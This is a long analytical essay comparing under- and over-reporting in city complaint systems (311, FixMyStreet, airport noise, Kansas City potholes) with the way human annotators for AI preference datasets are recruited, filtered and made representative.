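The comparison between boroughs is less reliable than the one between types of incident. Most incidents were reported only once, and their share is higher than a steady reporting rate would predict. Liu and colleagues therefore assumed that some incidents, such as a request to prune a particular tree, can only ever receive one report, and put the share of such incidents at 66%. Without this assumption, the twofold gap between Manhattan and Queens shrinks to about 3%, while hazards still have higher reporting rates than other incidents. The Manhattan result depends heavily on the assumption, although Liu and colleagues call the two sets of results similar. The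 threefold gap between tracts comes from a model with the same assumption, so it may be just as sensitive to it.

Storms made it possible to check the estimates, because they show roughly when a tree fell. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. The researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay and found a correlation of 0.88 between the groups' predicted and actual average delays. For single incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. Some of that scatter is unavoidable, because the time of the first call would still be random even if the reporting rate were known exactly. The estimates seem good enough to compare large groups of incidents, but not to tell when a particular tree fell. The test also can't cover trees that nobody reported.

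*Scaling the Queue* recommends correcting New York's complaint volumes with this method before training a system to prioritise complaints. Any city that makes this correction needs its own estimates. Liu and colleagues analysed 949,352 requests about streets and water in Chicago. People there again reported urgent problems faster, but people in richer areas and in areas with more graduates reported problems more slowly.

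### Why the studies disagree

Even within New York, the studies do not agree on who under-reports.

| Study | Problems | Income or rent | Graduates | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balachandar and colleagues | New York, five types | Richer areas report more | More graduates, more reports | Whiter areas report more |
| Liu and colleagues | New York, street trees | Richer areas report faster | Faster, but not with income included | Whiter areas faster, areas with more Black residents slower |
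| Liu and colleagues | Chicago, streets and water | Richer areas report more slowly | More graduates, slower reports | Areas with more Black residents slower |
| Kontokosta and colleagues | New York, heating | Areas with higher rents report more | More graduates, more reports | Whiter areas report more |
| Boxer and colleagues | New York, heating (first analysis) | Areas with higher rents report less | More graduates, fewer reports | Areas with more Black residents report more |

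The conflict between the last two rows is the most striking, because the studies cover the same problem in the same city and share two authors. Bad landlords could explain much of it. Boxer and colleagues suspect that managers in expensive areas fix the heating before anyone needs to call the city, and that neighbourhoods with more Black residents have more frequent and more serious failures. They warn against concluding that these residents are more willing to report.

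The New York studies that rely on inspections or duplicates deserve more weight, because neither method requires guessing from a building's age whether its heating works. Both kinds of study found that richer and whiter areas report more readily, though Chicago is a reason not to assume the same of every city.

### Would duplicates work for chat answers?

The duplicate method suits problems that many strangers pass in the street. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. A chat answer is private in a different way, because the model usually writes it for one person and nobody else sees it.

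A developer could get duplicate reports by showing the same answer to many users. If the answer contains a command that does not work, the first complaint alerts the developer, who can run the command and confirm the fault. Later complaints then show how readily users report it. The developer has an advantage over the city, because the product records how many people saw the answer, while nobody counts the people who walk past a fallen tree. Liu and colleagues suggest also using their method for software bugs, which are much like this case.

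It fails when users' decision to react depends on whether they like the answer. Suppose 1,000 people see the same answer and ten leave a heart. The developer would see the same ten hearts if only ten people liked it and all of them reacted, if 500 liked it and 2% of those reacted, or if everyone liked it and 1% reacted.

One report of a fallen tree is enough to establish the problem, because the tree is down for everybody, and an inspector can go and check. The first heart on an answer shows only that one person liked it. The second comes from someone with their own taste, who may like it for a different reason, and the developer still can't be certain what the other 998 users thought. No inspector can check whether a joke was funny or a reply too long, so the developer has to ask the silent users or make assumptions that the hearts alone cannot test.

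## Do those who report most get more service?

Individuals differ even more than neighbourhoods in how often they report problems. On FixMyStreet in Britain, 10% of users account for over 60% of reports, according to Matthews and colleagues. Whether these people also get most of the service depends on where they live, what they report, and how the council responds to many reports from one person.

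### Britain's heavy users

Matthews and colleagues found that FixMyStreet's heaviest users draw attention to poorer areas, even though the site's users are mostly older men and few belong to ethnic minorities.

They analysed 497,471 reports from England, Scotland and Wales between 2011 and 2015, sorted into small areas with average populations of about 900 to 1,700. They then counted again, keeping only one report per area from anyone who had made more than ten, which left 319,115 reports, about 36% fewer.

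An increase of one standard deviation in an area's deprivation multiplied the expected number of reports by 1.03 in the full count and by 0.97 with heavy users cut back. Matthews and colleagues call these figures odds ratios. Both estimates adjust for population, age, internet access and several other features of an area. They imply that an area one standard deviation more deprived than average sent about 6% more reports than an area one standard deviation less deprived than average in the full count, and about 6% fewer after the cut.

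The differences are small, and their direction changed when the researchers left out reports made through councils' own versions of the site. Heavy users in deprived areas seem to have partly made up for other residents who didn't report problems. Matthews and colleagues cite related research in which women in deprived neighbourhoods who reported more than 100 problems a year partly offset the reports that men sent from better-off places.

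The cut may also have removed reports of real problems. A conscientious resident might find 50 things to report a year on a street where people dump rubbish every week, but only two on a tidy street. Keeping one report from each makes the two streets look the same. The result may also depend on the threshold, since the researchers elsewhere define heavy users as people with more than 50 reports. They had no data on repairs. One of them works for mySociety, which runs the site.

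A developer who counted only one thumbs-up per user would make a similar cut, but the British result is a reason not to assume that the feedback would then be more representative.

### One house, 6,852 complaints

FixMyStreet shows users what others have already reported, which discourages duplicates, so a heavy user's reports probably concern many different problems. Aircraft noise complaints are different because one person can complain about every plane.

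Dourado and Russell (2016), in *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, collected complaint figures from nine large American airports. Reagan National Airport in Washington received 8,760 complaints in 2015, of which 6,852, or 78%, came from two people in one house in the affluent neighbourhood of Foxhall. Together they complained almost 19 times a day. In Denver, one person who lived 30 miles from the airport made 73% of the year's complaints.

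The publisher, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes its ideas as "market-oriented", and MPR News' *Researchers* (2016) calls it "a generally anti-regulation organization". Dourado and Russell worry that noise rules are too strict, and some of their examples look chosen for effect. Their summary table uses September data for Las Vegas, when one caller made 98% of the complaints, while in August the figure was 56%.

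But the counts come from airport records, and newer official figures are just as lopsided. The Maryland Aviation Administration's *Annual Operations and Noise Report* (2026) covers Baltimore/Washington airport, which received 119,630 complaints from 569 people in 2025. Ten people sent 77% of them, and one person sent 29,039, or about 80 a day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also takes complaints directly. Its *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns* lists 26,390 complaints from 6,947 people across the United States in the same year. Of those people, 168 repeat complainers, or about 2%, sent 62% of the complaints.

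The number of complaints per person varies widely with the method of complaining. At Baltimore/Washington airport, 83 people phoned and made 137 complaints, an average of fewer than two each. The 332 people who used the web form averaged 66 complaints, and the 134 who used Airnoise.io, an outside service, averaged 703. The technology may not explain the whole gap, because keen complainers probably look for the easiest method, much as keen reporters in Boston chose the city's app.

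Totals like these are a poor guide to changes in noise. *Complaints about airplane noise rise at Reagan National, Dulles* (Aratani, 2023) reports about 178,500 complaints over flights at Reagan National in 2022, about 20 times as many as in 2015, and the noise is unlikely to have grown that much.

### What the complaints achieve

Dourado and Russell suspect that this small group influences national policy. Their main evidence, which they call circumstantial, is that the FAA keeps tightening its aircraft noise standards. But the FAA could have tightened them because engines became quieter, or because many people who never complain also dislike the noise. Dourado and Russell had no data on complaints sent to the FAA or to members of Congress, through which the group would presumably exert this influence.

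The complaints seem to achieve little locally. In the Maryland Aviation Administration's *2024 Q4 Report* (2025), officials explain that filing a complaint will not get an individual the change they want, and that only the FAA can alter flight paths. The FAA lists repeat complaints among those it does not answer.

Complaints don't determine who can get help with the noise, either. The programmes that the FAA funds around Baltimore/Washington use a threshold of 65 decibels, averaged over 24 hours with ten decibels added to flights at night. A house below that threshold is ineligible, even with 29,039 complaints. None of the 569 complainants in 2025 lived where the noise reached the threshold, perhaps because few people live so close to the runways, and 78% lived where the average was below 55 decibels.

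That protects the budget from a few very persistent people, but it may also exclude some with a real grievance. Friedt and Cohen studied homes near Minneapolis-Saint Paul airport and found that complaints reliably measured residents' annoyance and were associated with lower house prices. They criticise earlier research for relying on official noise maps, which cover a limited area. The spread of complaints across a region shows where noise bothers people, even though one person's 80 complaints a day may show little about how loud the planes are.

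### Pothole repairs in Kansas City

Potholes allow a better test, because a city can inspect its streets and count its repairs. Kontokosta and Hong (2020), in *Bias in smart city governance*, did this for Kansas City, Missouri. They divided the city into squares of 500 by 500 metres and used inspectors' scores for nearly 30,000 stretches of street, on a scale where a newly paved street gets 100. They then calculated how many complaints about street conditions to expect from each square:

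$$EC_k = u \times \frac{100 - S_k}{100} \times L_k \times H_k$$

$EC_k$ is the expected number of complaints from square $k$, and $S_k$ is the average score of its streets. $L_k$ is the length of its streets in miles, and $H_k$ is the number of parcels (plots of land), used as a proxy for households. The constant $u$ is the citywide average number of complaints per street mile per parcel, 0.0036. A square with two miles of street and 500 parcels should therefore produce 1.8 complaints if its average score is 50, and 0.9 if its average score is 75.

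Kontokosta and Hong divided the actual number of complaints in each square by the expected number. They classed the 407 squares with a ratio below one as under-reporting and the 583 with a ratio above one as over-reporting.

| | Under-reporting squares | Over-reporting squares |
|---|---|---|
| Median income | $35,626 | $76,768 |
| Households in poverty | 26% | 8% |
| Black residents | 55% | 11% |
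| White residents | 34% | 80% |
| Residents with a graduate degree | 6% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with street maintenance, out of 5 | 2.15 | 2.91 |
| Street score | 43 or 48 | 68 |

The street score for under-reporting squares is 43.00 in the paper's table and 48.00 in its text.

People in the under-reporting squares used 311 mainly for public safety problems and especially for the condition of properties. In the over-reporting squares, more than half of all complaints concerned nuisances such as trash, trees and sidewalks. Kontokosta and Hong think residents with serious problems nearby save their complaints for those. If so, a shortage of pothole reports may reflect priorities more than a lack of skill or trust.

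Repairs differed less between over-reporting and under-reporting squares than one might expect. In 2017, the city fixed 644 potholes in under-reporting squares and 985 in over-reporting ones, according to the paper's table (the text says 958). Kontokosta and Hong give averages of 2.40 and 2.91 repairs per square, but dividing the totals by all the squares in each group gives about 1.6 and 1.7. The median wait between complaint and repair was four days in both groups. But the under-reporting squares had worse streets, so similar numbers of repairs could still leave more of their potholes unfilled.

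The researchers then calculated how three rules would share about 1,665 repairs among neighbourhoods grouped by income. The first rule follows the number of pothole complaints, and the second follows the inspectors' street scores. The third follows "bias-adjusted" complaints, Kontokosta and Hong's term for each square's pothole complaints multiplied by its ratio of expected to actual street complaints.

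| Income group | By complaints | By street score | By adjusted complaints | Actual repairs per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 413 | 543 | 626 | 0.022 |
| Second quarter | 453 | 425 | 395 | 0.034 |
| Third quarter | 397 | 378 | 323 | 0.041 |
| Richest quarter | 401 | 319 | 320 | 0.016 |

The complaints rule here gives the poorest quarter slightly more repairs than the richest, but it fails to account for the poorest quarter's worse streets. Allocating repairs by street score would give that quarter another 130.

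Actual repairs per mile rose with income across the three poorer quarters, then fell to their lowest level in the richest, which also had the best streets. The poorest quarter got about half as many repairs per mile as the third-poorest, despite having worse streets. (These figures seem to be in a different unit from the paper's expected repairs per mile, which range from 0.90 to 1.57, so they can only be compared with each other.) Kansas City's repairs followed neither income nor need very closely, and the data only weakly support the claim that neighbourhoods which complain more get more potholes filled.

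### What the benchmark builds in

The finding that poorer areas under-report depends on the formula for expected complaints, which multiplies street length by the number of parcels. A square with twice the street length and twice as many parcels is therefore expected to send four times as many complaints. As a result, densely built areas can appear to under-report even if each household complains as often as households elsewhere.

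Over-reporting squares averaged 3.10 pothole complaints, about a quarter more than the 2.51 in under-reporting squares. When Kontokosta and Hong divide by street miles and parcels, the gap becomes tenfold, at 0.058 against 0.0056. Most of that gap apparently arises because the over-reporting squares contain fewer streets and homes.

A ratio of one is also not a neutral dividing line. Suppose complaints from a square match the citywide average rate per mile and parcel exactly, and its streets score 60. The expected number of complaints is then only 40% of the actual number, so the square counts as over-reporting by a factor of 2.5. Worse streets raise the expected number, which makes a square more likely to count as under-reporting. The definition therefore partly explains why under-reporting squares have worse streets.

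A more basic problem is that the adjustment can cancel out what residents reported. Suppose the formula predicts 20 street complaints from each of two squares. Residents of one send 10, including four about potholes, and residents of the other send 40, including 16 about potholes. The adjustment doubles the first square's pothole complaints and halves the second's, so both end up with eight. Whenever potholes make up the same share of complaints in two places, any difference between their adjusted counts comes from the formula. The "bias-adjusted" count is then only as good as its benchmark. It gives the poorest quarter 83 more repairs than the street scores do, but inspectors did not find 83 more potholes there.

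I would still expect the direction of the finding to be right.

In the under-reporting squares, inspections found worse streets and residents were less satisfied, yet they sent no more complaints. This fits the pattern Cook and colleagues found in Houston, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

### Trees for those who ask

A request for a new street tree is closer to a preference label than a pothole report is, because it expresses a wish rather than describing a problem that exists whether or not anyone reports it. New York used to accept such requests from the public. Garg compared the number of requests across ZIP code areas from 2015 to 2024, adjusting for population. Residents of richer areas requested more trees. Each additional point on the city's heat vulnerability index, a rough measure of the need for shade, was associated with 149 fewer requests.

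If the city had planted trees wherever people asked for them, more would have gone to places that needed them less. The city no longer takes these requests. Its parks department plans to plant on a regular cycle instead, starting with the neighbourhoods most vulnerable to heat.

Garg's analysis covers requests, not planted trees, so it cannot show how much the old system favoured richer areas. He also sees the city's decision as a warning, because he fears that officials will abandon public participation if its results look unfair. He would rather keep the information residents provide and make sure that those who don't ask still get decent service. For shade, at least, the city had a reasonable measure of need to use instead.

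### Equal treatment of unequal reports

Cities could also make matters worse by responding more slowly to poor neighbourhoods. Clark, Brudney and colleagues (2019), in *Do Advanced Information Technologies Produce Equitable Government Responses in Coproduction*, checked for this in 15 American cities between 2007 and 2016. They found no systematic bias against poorer residents or minorities. Some cities responded more slowly to requests from poorer or minority neighbourhoods and others more quickly, but the differences were too small to matter much in practice.

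This is good news about how cities handle requests, but it concerns only reported problems. Imagine two districts with 100 potholes each. Residents report 60 of them in one district and 20 in the other, and the city fixes 90% of reported potholes equally quickly in both.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 100 | 100 |
| Reported | 60 | 20 |
| Fixed | 54 | 18 |
| Share of reports that lead to a repair | 90% | 90% |
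| Share of potholes fixed | 54% | 18% |

If a city responds to all reports equally quickly, a district that files three times as many reports as another will get three times as many repairs, but a study of response times would find no inequality. Repairs will be skewed in the same way as reports unless the city also looks for problems itself.

FixMyStreet seems to work this way. Mellon and colleagues combined 71,493 reports from 2012 with data on local areas. In their preliminary results, presented in slides, the chance that a council fixed a problem within 35 days was unrelated to the area's education level or social class. They concluded that councils mostly reproduced any inequality in the reports.

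That inequality was smaller than the users' demographics would suggest. Areas with more educated residents sent many more reports, but the link with social class was weak, and ethnicity made no difference. A white man of 55 who reports a broken street light may live in a mixed area, where everyone benefits from the repair.

### Where the link breaks

Mellon and colleagues found that the skew did not carry over at some stage on each of four platforms: FixMyStreet, online voting on public spending in Brazil, the drafting of a constitution in Iceland with suggestions from the public, and petitions on Change.org.

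The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul lets residents vote, online or in person, on how to spend part of its budget. Online voters came from more privileged groups, but a study of 1.3 million online votes and 5.8 million in-person votes found no significant difference in which proposals people supported. One possible reason is that earlier stages of the process had already filtered the proposals. The state must also distribute the money by a formula that favours poorer areas, regardless of turnout. The study had no direct data on which projects the state completed, so the claim that poorer areas benefit is based on the formula.

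On Change.org, men start more petitions than women, but women's petitions are more likely to succeed. Animals were the subject of 18% of the petitions women started, 6% of those men started, and 15% of the successful ones. Far more people sign petitions than write them, and the signers help decide which ones attract attention.

The finding for Change.org is less settled than those for the other platforms. In the slides, it was the only platform where unequal participation led directly to unequal results, as critics fear. In the finished paper, the researchers concluded that no platform worked that way. The answer may depend largely on whether one looks at who starts petitions, who signs them or which ones succeed.

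Participation can also bring little response. The slides describe U-Report, UNICEF's text-message service in Uganda. Its users differed greatly from the population, but only four of 27 members of parliament said that it had influenced their decisions or actions in some way. The Open Government Partnership describes a wider review of such platforms by Peixoto and Fox, in which institutions responded little in more than half of the cases. Several of those cases had far more users than expected.

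In a summary for the World Bank, the researchers argue that a platform's design and the government's response matter as much as who takes part. The evidence supports the slightly narrower claim that unequal participation did not lead directly to equally unequal benefits in these four cases. The reason was different in each case, and on a platform without a vetted ballot or a formula for poorer areas, benefits may be as unequal as participation.

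### One set of reports, four results

A city can make very different decisions from the same reports. Suppose it can afford 12 pothole repairs. The north has 10 potholes, and the south has 20. Residents of each half have reported nine different potholes. In the north, 20 people sent 45 reports, 26 of them from one man, while 10 people in the south sent 15.

| The city shares out repairs by | North | South | Repairs in the north | Repairs in the south |
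|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 45 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Number of people reporting | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Number of different potholes reported | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Number of potholes that inspectors find | 10 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

The south's share of the repairs rises from a quarter to two thirds across the rows, even though nobody's behaviour changes. The rules also differ in how much power they give one person. If the north's most frequent reporter stopped reporting, the north would lose about two of its nine repairs under the first rule and almost none under the second. Under the third, it would lose repairs only if he had found potholes that nobody else reported. Under the last, it would lose none, because his reports never counted.

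Developers who train on users' reactions can apply the first rule by counting every heart, or the second by counting each user once. The last rule requires something to inspect. Questions of taste have nothing to inspect, so with them it matters more whether developers count hearts or users.

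## Who are the people paid to judge model answers?

A city has to work with whoever reports potholes, but developers who pay people to judge model answers can choose those people, tell them what to look for and discard judgments they distrust. Developers leave many of these choices to vendors, which recruit and manage the annotators. Skew in the data can therefore come from whom a developer hires and whose judgments it keeps, as well as from which annotators decide to take the job.

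### From recruitment to dataset

The chipmaker NVIDIA has described most of these steps for one large dataset. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and 17 language models wrote the answers. Scale AI recruited the annotators for general questions, science and code. A second vendor, Translated, recruited those for 13 languages other than English.

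Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and language annotators had to be fluent. These specialists judged 54% of the comparisons.

Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. They used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained each rating in a sentence or two. They had written instructions to mark down answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. They could search the web but not use a language model.

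People and judgments dropped out at several points:

| Step | Who decides | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | NVIDIA | Prompts and answers that look unsafe |
| Recruiting | Scale AI and Translated | People the vendors don't reach |
| Entry rules | NVIDIA and its vendors | People without the degree, experience or fluency |
| Judging | Any one annotator | Pairs in which that person finds neither answer valid |
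| Removing outliers | NVIDIA | All but the three judgments closest to each other |
| Checking agreement | NVIDIA | Pairs on which even those three differ by more than two points |
| Training the reward model | NVIDIA | Pairs whose average rounds to zero |

Suppose five people compare two wedding toasts. Three prefer the second toast and give a score of 2, and two prefer the first and give −2. The rule for outliers keeps only the three matching scores, so the pair ends up with a final score of 2 and perfect agreement, although 40% of the judges preferred the first toast. If only three people had judged the pair and split two to one, the next rule would have removed it.

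The remaining judgments agree closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues credit this partly to the filtering, so the figure can't show how much people in general would agree about these answers.

The choice of vendor may also matter. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts of 2 or −2, while the scores from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, though the prompts in other languages may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the answers.

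### Screening for agreement

Before anyone labelled training data, OpenAI's InstructGPT team had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model answers. It looked for candidates who agreed with its researchers about 75% of the time. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts. The team could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

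The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, and agreement would be 72.6% if, in every pair of answers, 84% of labelers preferred the same one. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged different material, but there is no sign in these figures that the test made labelers agree more.

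There are good reasons to remove annotators who click at random or don't understand the task. They often disagree with their colleagues, but so do careful people with unusual tastes, and agreement scores can't be used to tell these groups apart. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor removed annotators who consistently had low agreement with others. The vendor and the researchers together excluded about half of all annotations, while acknowledging that people may disagree because of individual preferences rather than mistakes.

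Annotators disagree often enough for such filters to matter. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. Annotators disagreed on which answer was better in about 39% of the pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

### Young graduates and 20 busy workers

Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 labelers answered an anonymous demographic survey. Half were men and 44% were women. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. In this sample, 22% is only about four people, and the labelers who didn't respond may have been different.

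These labelers judged answers to other people's requests, more than 96% of which were in English, and had to work out what the user wanted. The developer told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders, so a label partly reflects what the developer asked for.

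Anthropic relied much more on a few people. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and later others through Upwork. They found that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. They reviewed these people's conversations with the model and kept working throughout the project with those who wrote well and on varied subjects.

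*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators. If the 80% figure held for the whole dataset, the busiest 20 annotators made about 6,800 comparisons each and the other 95 made about 360 each. That split is nearly as lopsided as the noise complaints at Reagan National airport. But the two complainers there kept writing because they wanted to, while Anthropic identified its most productive workers and gave more work to the ones it liked.

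Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they did not filter workers by the labels they gave. When they checked afterwards, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. For example, workers often preferred answers with broken web links. The team also tried recruiting outside the United States but judged the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

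Outsiders can't tell whether the busiest 20 had different tastes from the other 95, because the released data does not show who made which judgment. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, note that two other well-known datasets, Safe RLHF and OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, also omit this information. They ask developers to publish anonymous codes for annotators, like the codes that let researchers follow individual 311 users in Boston.

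### What is known about newer pools

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, although they could have used the strongest language models as judges. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that expert judgments remain valuable.

Requiring expertise makes sense for code, where an annotator has to notice that a program will fail. It also means that more of the judges have degrees and professional experience. That matters little when they judge whether a program runs, but they may have their own preferences about how long or formal an explanation should be.

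NVIDIA's account cannot show who labels data for the strongest closed models. To judge how representative those annotators are, outsiders would need to know how many people took part, where they live, how the work was divided among them and how many judgments the developer discarded. Lambert describes preference data as a closely guarded competitive advantage, which suggests that outsiders will rarely learn all of this.

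### Recruiting for breadth

Some researchers have deliberately recruited a wider range of annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them £9 an hour. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers recruited people in other countries through 33 separate studies so that the national groups most active on Prolific would not dominate.

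Participants first described themselves and their values, then chatted with language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what a good answer was. The sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

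Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a larger dataset called Community Alignment. Its 3,603 annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of their comparisons were in languages other than English. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The full pool was not balanced, but the researchers created a subset of 2,215 people that was balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

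| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Average judgments per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | More than 6,400 | 40,476 | About 19, after filtering |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 |

The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, both close to the average. If a few people had made most of the comparisons, the averages would be far above the medians. Both projects therefore seem to have avoided the concentration in Anthropic's early data.

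PRISM also shows why recruitment matters. When Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by participants' ratings, the order depended on whose ratings they included. One model dropped four places among Americans, another dropped seven among people from Asia, and a third rose seven among people from Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

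They then simulated small panels that each choose one model for everybody. Panels of American men tended to choose models that suited the American sample as a whole less well than the models mixed panels chose. More surprisingly, all-white panels of 100 chose models that did slightly better for the overall sample than representative panels did, but worse for people who were not white.

Even the most popular model in the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others. Chance would give 25%, so people did share some tastes, but a majority still preferred another model.

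### A wide range of people, a narrow range of answers

Annotators can only choose among the answers they see. If a grieving user would like a religious reply and all the answers are secular, no label will record that preference.

To measure this problem, Zhang and colleagues first commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. The samples matched the national populations on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a toast, and chose among answers that the researchers had selected to express different values. These values varied along two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression.

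People in every country varied widely on both scales. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers were almost always secular and in favour of self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values.

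The variety of answers affects what a model can learn from them. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and had an automated judge always choose the answer closest to a particular value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers barely moved towards that value. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat the versions from before fine-tuning on that value about 70 to 90% of the time. PRISM's original answers came from 21 different models, so using many models had not provided enough variety.

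Newer models seem to give similar answers even to questions that divide people. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 social dilemmas, with ten human annotators for each. Even where the annotators split about evenly, answers from ten models of different families agreed with each other at least 83% of the time on average. A developer who collects answers from several companies' models to get variety may therefore find little of it.

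### How much do demographics explain?

Balancing a panel by age, gender and ethnicity helps most if those characteristics predict what people prefer. Studies find some differences between groups, but also much disagreement within each group.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. But neither politics nor ethnicity significantly predicted toxicity ratings, and only age significantly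 predicted helpfulness ratings.

Raters differed on 85.3% of the items, but this counts a 4 and a 5 as disagreement, and three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time. A better measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group the researchers checked, including 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. Hiring more women would add women's average view to the data, but the women would still often disagree with each other.

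*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found similarly weak links between people's characteristics and how they labelled social media posts about American elections. On Cramér's V, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the strongest link was 0.27, between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation. The figures for education and area of residence were 0.15 or less. The study didn't cover chatbot answers, but one would expect politics to matter at least as much when people judge election posts.

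Nationality may explain even less for everyday requests. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the two scales of values varied greatly within countries but explained little of the difference between countries. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were not political. So a company that adds annotators from five more countries may gain languages and local knowledge without adding much variety in this kind of preference.

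Demographics can still decide which answer wins a close vote, even when they explain very little of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer the first of two answers. With equal numbers of men and women, knowing someone's gender raises the chance of guessing their choice correctly from 50% to only 55%, and Cramér's V is 0.1. Yet by majority vote, a large panel of women would choose the first answer and a large panel of men the second.

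### Do labels record preferences at all?

The discussion so far assumes that annotators have preferences and that their labels record them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Such people may have had no opinion and answered to be polite. Others form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

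The most direct test of a rater's consistency is to ask the same person twice. In PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points.

The researchers also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Most people were reasonably consistent, but across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in about one case in six. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

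The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Its appendix suggests that both figures overstate the effect. The 13 points are the difference in mean rating between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points.

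To measure the reversals, the researchers simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, using only consistent annotators changed the majority judgment on 17 prompts, and using only inconsistent ones changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to combine the two. If so, removing inconsistent annotators reversed about 11% of the judgments, which is still a lot for a dataset meant to teach a model what is harmful.

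The more serious problem is how this analysis defines inconsistency. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But requests on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who gives a harm rating of 10 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 90 to a request for methods would look less consistent than someone who gives both 90. The less consistent half of raters also gave lower harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards permissiveness. Some of these raters may have been making finer distinctions, and filtering them out would raise the average harm rating without making the data more accurate.

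Screening by background would not solve the problem either, because age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent annotators were.

Repeating a few questions would avoid the trouble with themes, and it would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 annotations, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Unlike filters based on agreement, the repeated questions would let a developer distinguish annotators who contradict themselves from those who only disagree with other annotators.

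## Who reacts to answers inside chat products, and what do models learn from it?

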